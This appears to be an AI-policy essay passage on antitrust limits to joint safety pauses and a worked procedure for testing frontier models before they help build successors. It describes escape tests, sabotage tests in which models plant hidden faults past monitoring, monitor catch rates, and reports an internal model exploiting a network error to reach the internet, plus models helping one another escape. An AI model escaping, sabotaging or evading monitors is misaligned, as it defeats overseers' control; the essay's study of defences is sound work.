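The agency's halt passes all four tests, although its safety condition is imperfect. A system that catches 95 of 100 attempts could have a true success rate from about 89% to 98%, and a capable model might try something the testers never thought of. The halt could therefore end too early, which would be a safety mistake but wouldn't make the halt a cartel.

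The chief executives' agreement fails every test, even if all four sincerely fear another accident. It also does little to reduce that danger, because training continues.

Real cases will often be mixed, and some failures are easier to excuse than others. Discussing discounts, for example, is very hard to justify on safety grounds. But if several companies discovered overnight that their models were helping one another to escape, they might have to stop training before any official could act. A joint halt of 72 hours, reported to the government at once, would be reasonable even though the companies had decided on it themselves.

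Passing these tests would not make a private agreement legal. The agency's halt is lawful mainly because Congress authorised it. If the companies copied the halt's terms into a contract among themselves, the engineers' case would still apply.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has since slowed part of its work without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

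A delay by Anthropic alone is much safer legally than a joint pause, because the section of the Sherman Act that the plaintiff subscribers rely on prohibits only agreements. The subscribers accept that a company may slow down alone. Anthropic can also end its delay whenever it likes, and the delay doesn't restrict any rival.

The drawback is that rivals can continue development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model and could easily be wrong, but even a postponement several times longer would be a small gain for a costly decision.

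A joint delay would probably achieve more, but it would also give the plaintiffs the evidence they lack. If OpenAI or Google now announced its own six-week delay, the plaintiffs would probably present it as a result of the September agreement. The law allows a company to watch a rival and independently decide to do the same. Either company would be wise to decide without talking to Anthropic and to record its own safety reasons.

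## One AI safety rule taken through the full procedure

A government could go further than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait and require every frontier developer to test a new model before using it to help build the next one. This rule is a hard case for a Champagne-style procedure because it covers models that a company may never sell, and its tests would soon go out of date.

The rule addresses a real risk. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Models that do research also work close to the systems that train their successors. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training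 while it improved its safeguards.

### The rule

The worked rule is invented, as are its deadlines:

*A developer may not give a new frontier model access to the code, data or computers it uses to develop later models until the model has passed the required evaluations and the authority has received the full results.*

Lorica thinks a rule like this is practical in principle, but wants to know who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. He also asks what counts as self-improvement. Does it include a coding agent tidying up a training pipeline, or one running experiments and picking the best results?

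Anthropic's promise depends on the purpose of the work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". An inspector would struggle to establish what a piece of code was for, but could check access logs to see whether the model had reached the training system. The rule in this example therefore restricts the model's access to that system, much as Champagne's growers replaced a vague herbicide ban with a set distance. Safety researchers could use the model earlier on computers with no connection to the training systems.

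The rule requires three evaluations:

- Testers try to get the model to break out of a copy of the company's research network. If they succeed once, the model fails.
- Testers tell the model to plant hidden faults in code and training data, in 60 staged attempts. The company's monitoring must catch all 60.
- Testers measure how much the model speeds up AI research, and the authority receives the result. This test has no passing mark, because nobody has agreed on a way to measure progress towards self-improvement, as Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out.

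### A timetable of 110 days

Suppose Congress has created an industry body to draft rules, and an authority that can approve a draft, send it back, amend it or write its own. On day 0 the authority orders a draft and publishes a fallback rule: a flat 60-day wait before any new frontier model may work on its successors. That is the lower end of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. The fallback takes effect on day 110 unless the authority has approved something better. Companies would dislike the fallback because a safe model would have to wait as long as a dangerous one. They would therefore have a strong reason to produce a good draft on time.

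| Stage | Days allowed | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 45 | 45 |
| Publication and objections | 21 | 66 |
| Examination by the authority | 30 | 96 |
| Preparation before the rule takes effect | 14 | 110 |

This is about 3.6 months, which is also how long the time horizons of frontier models take to double, according to Kinniment and colleagues at METR. Models could therefore complete tasks about twice as long by the time the rule took effect. That pace is fairly well established, although ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so a company might release one or two new models while the procedure ran.

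INAO's procedure would be far too slow for AI. Champagne's vine-spacing change took 293 days from the national committee's vote to the ministers' approval, not counting the drafting, and was quicker than most such changes. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow more than sixfold in that time. In the AI timetable, the steps after drafting take 65 days. Much of the time saved comes from fixed deadlines, and AI developers can also try out a proposed test in days, whereas a vineyard trial takes years.

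### Drafting, days 1 to 45

The body's technical staff write the draft with engineers on loan from the companies, and its board votes on it. The most likely distortion is a set of tests that the members' models already pass. A majority of independent directors would help prevent this, provided they stay independent. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Mark Thomas would give independents a similar margin of two or three. His earlier forum post gave every company a seat, but he would now have the companies elect their representatives, which makes it harder for any one firm to push a rule that suits only itself.

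He would also require each independent candidate to win the support of most of the industry directors, so that companies respect the board. This seems a mistake, because there are so few companies that they could easily agree to block any candidate they disliked. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from public priorities. It would be safer for the authority to confirm the independents without an industry vote.

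The state, not the drafting body, decides which developers the rule covers and sets the passing marks. Thomas would start with developers of models trained using at least 10^26 operations and let the supervisor update the figure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes covering developers that use more than 10^25 operations and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic's threshold suits this rule better because the spending test would catch a company that had rich investors and used its best model only internally.

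The drafting body doesn't make decisions about pace either. It can propose how to test a model, but not a minimum wait or a cap on training. By contrast, the standards body Hassabis wants would both vet models and slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. A leader can sincerely want a slowdown and still benefit from one that preserves its lead. Even OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, which Khan examines clause by clause, would leave decisions about pace to democratic governments.

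### Objections and examination, days 46 to 96

The body then publishes the draft, and anyone may object. INAO's procedure limits objections to the passages that would change, but here people can also object to what the draft leaves out. A security researcher might point out that the sabotage test covers one copy of a model at a time, while the company runs thousands together. The exact test tasks would stay secret, but the kinds of task and the passing marks would be public.

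Large companies can send hundreds of pages of comments, while outsiders may need most of the 21 days to understand the draft. The body should therefore publish working versions from about day 15 and answer every serious objection in writing. The authority would read the objections along with the answers, so the drafters could not quietly drop an inconvenient objection.

The main danger during the examination is approval by default. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to submit models for a government evaluation before release, but let them release a model if the evaluators missed the deadline. Khan observes that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up. In the worked procedure, the 60-day wait takes effect if the authority rejects the draft or doesn't decide, so companies gain nothing from overloading the authority.

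The authority could also pay outside testers to look for weaknesses in the draft, for example by training a small model to plant faults that the proposed tests miss. If the testers succeeded, the authority could amend the tests or send them back with an example of a fault they missed.

### Entry into force, days 97 to 110

A developer might rush a new model into research use on day 109 and argue that the rule did not apply to it. So the rule should cover every frontier model in use, however old, and give developers 30 days to test the ones they already have.

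Congress could also create a gap by cancelling state laws too early. Khan warns that this would remove working rules before federal ones exist. California's requirement to report on risks from internal use should therefore stay in force until at least day 110.

### Inspection

A developer would notify the authority 30 days before it expected to finish training a model, and the authority would assign the inspectors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient evaluator. The inspectors would have ten days to run the tests, and the authority would have four days to read the results. This is tight compared with the month METR had with unreleased models from four companies in spring 2026 (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

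A company could also get through a strict test by taking it repeatedly. Monitoring that catches 95% of sabotage has only about a 5% chance of catching all 60 attempts (0.95^60). If the company takes the test ten times with fresh attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 38%. Inspectors should therefore report every attempt and allow another only after the company has changed something that could plausibly fix the problem. Even monitoring that catches 99% of sabotage would fail the test about 45% of the time. That may be acceptable when failing leads to a repair and another test, but companies would be entitled to argue for a longer test that allowed a few misses.

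The authority would receive the full results, without redactions like those in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. It could then check whether the company had good reasons for what it removed from the public version. Khan also wants companies to file an unredacted copy with a regulator. The drafting body should not receive one, because its members would see their rivals' secrets. The authority's files would need very strong protection, since the Council on Foreign Relations expects any body with early access to every company's models to become a leading target for spies.

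A model that passed could start research after 14 days, but one that failed would stay locked until its developer fixed the problem. Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines that six more generations of models might lead to dangerously capable AI, and six 14-day waits add up to only 84 days. His objection also applies to this rule if the tests are too easy, because the rule would then only delay research by two weeks. Congress or the authority could add a longer minimum wait, although Lorica doubts that months of public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to research tools.

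### Penalties

An industry body might be lenient with its members, so the authority decides the penalty, which should depend on what the developer stood to gain. Suppose using a model two weeks early is worth $200 million to a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, and the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught. The fine must exceed $800 million, or 2% of revenue, to make cheating unprofitable. A fixed maximum of $1 million would be far too low, but Anthropic proposes penalties tied to worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations, which could reach that level.

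The authority could also copy INAO's treatment of SAS Chopin, which lost the right to use the Champagne name for everything produced on one press. If a developer used an unapproved model to build its successor, the authority could bar sales of the successor until inspectors had checked the affected code and data. The penalty would then affect a product the developer wants to sell, even if it never intended to sell the unapproved model.

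Passing the tests would not protect the developer from lawsuits. Amodei argues that compliance with AI legislation should not provide such protection, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A voluntary scheme might need a liability shield to attract members, but a compulsory one does not.

### Revision, expiry and emergencies

Thomas points out that once an industry body has met its legal duty, its best strategy is to stop writing rules. The rule in this example therefore expires after 180 days. By then, time horizons would have roughly tripled at METR's rate, and the tests might have become too easy.

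When the rule expires, the 60-day wait replaces it, so companies that dislike the rule can't simply stall until it disappears. To avoid the wait, the body has to begin a full revision by the rule's 70th day. If the tests still worked, the authority could renew the rule after a shorter round of objections.

Frequent expiry would create a lot of work. Ten rules that each lasted 180 days would need about 20 renewals or revisions a year, and INAO has had to limit Champagne's growers to one request a year partly because it lacks staff. Only rules that depend on model tests should expire this quickly. A requirement to keep access logs could easily last three years.

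The ordinary procedure takes 110 days, which is too long for some problems. Suppose inspectors discover that a model can spread sabotage over 20 small code changes, each of which looks harmless. The authority could add a test for this within three days by emergency order. A 90-day order would lapse 20 days before the ordinary procedure could replace it, so the order should last 120 days. France's emergency order on champagne's strength only adjusted an existing limit, whereas an AI authority would need the power to add a new test.

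A government can also use emergency powers to punish a company it dislikes. An order should therefore apply to every frontier developer, come with published reasons, and be renewable only once, on new evidence. The authority may have to keep details of the sabotage method secret, but it could still show them to a judge.

### Can so few companies regulate themselves?

Champagne has more than 16,000 growers, but Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. A group that small can agree informally on a weak draft, and each company will hesitate to accuse a rival that may soon inspect it. Lorica doesn't think the companies should write their own rules at all, although he accepts that regulators need their technical advice.

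This is a good argument against letting the companies inspect and punish one another, and the worked procedure gives those jobs to the authority. It is a weaker argument against letting them help write a draft that independent directors must approve and the authority can replace. But that arrangement is far from self-regulation, and even further from Champagne, where the growers' union controls the drafting.

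The small number of companies makes inspection easier. If five developers each produced a new frontier model every 2.5 months, inspectors would have 24 models to test a year. At 14 days each, the tests would take one team 336 days, and several teams could share the work when models arrive together. The authority could test every model, while Champagne's outside inspectors might see a grower once in 25 years.

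### Can the authority judge a draft?

A government agency normally could not match the $1 million salaries that Thomas expects an industry body to pay, so the people examining a draft might know less than the people who wrote it. Khan warns that a government that merely ratifies companies' proposals would not meet OpenAI's own standard of democratic decision-making.

The fallback reduces this problem. If officials cannot tell whether a draft is any good, they can refuse it, and the 60-day wait applies until the companies explain it better. The authority could also hire outside evaluators on contract at market rates. Neither measure helps much if a bad draft looks convincing, so Congress should not adopt this procedure unless the authority also has a permanent group of engineers who can build and break tests themselves.

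### Who should pay?

The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose products they rated. It would have the safety specifications funded only by neutral sources outside the industry. Companies could fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

Thomas would instead put a levy on providers of computing power, within limits set by law as a percentage of spending on computing. If that spending were $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough to employ 100 engineers at $1 million each and leave half for everything else. No single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. The funding would not be fully separate from the developers, because companies such as Google both provide computing power and develop frontier models,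 and the council would presumably still object to the source of the money.

Gadinis favours another model, from accounting. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, its successor became independent of the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards.

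The power to withhold the body's money seems more dangerous than where the money comes from. Congress should therefore set the levy by law, have the state collect it, and use part of it to pay for tests, so that a new company does not face a large bill when it reaches the frontier. The engineers who write specifications should have fixed terms and no shares in AI companies. Purely neutral funding would be better, but an annual budget from Congress would let politicians threaten to cut off the body's money instead.

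### The case for a direct regulator

The simplest alternative is for a government agency to write the rule and run the tests itself. Khan argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private system when there are only about five companies to assess. The government already has classified intelligence and weapons experts, and could acquire the model access and technical talent it lacks.

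An agency that wrote the rule itself would not need a separate 30-day examination of somebody else's draft. It would avoid much of the constitutional argument about private rule-making, and voters would know whom to blame for a weak test. It could still consult the companies, as the European AI Office's experts did, without giving them votes on the text.

Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let an agency pay as well and move as quickly as an industry body, and an agency would also be under the president's control. These are serious practical objections in the United States, but the second also applies to the authority that approves an industry body's drafts. In the worked procedure, that authority sets the thresholds, assigns the inspectors and decides the penalties, so the independent board would protect little besides the drafting from political pressure.

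For this rule, a direct regulator looks better if Congress will let it hire the necessary engineers. Co-regulation would have to produce better tests, on time, to justify its extra complexity. The authority could compare the tests by training 20 small models with hidden faults and giving them to both the industry body and a government team. If the industry body's tests found 18 of the faults and the government's found 12, that would be a good reason to let the industry body draft the tests. If the results were about equal, or the body missed its deadline twice, Congress should give the drafting to the agency.
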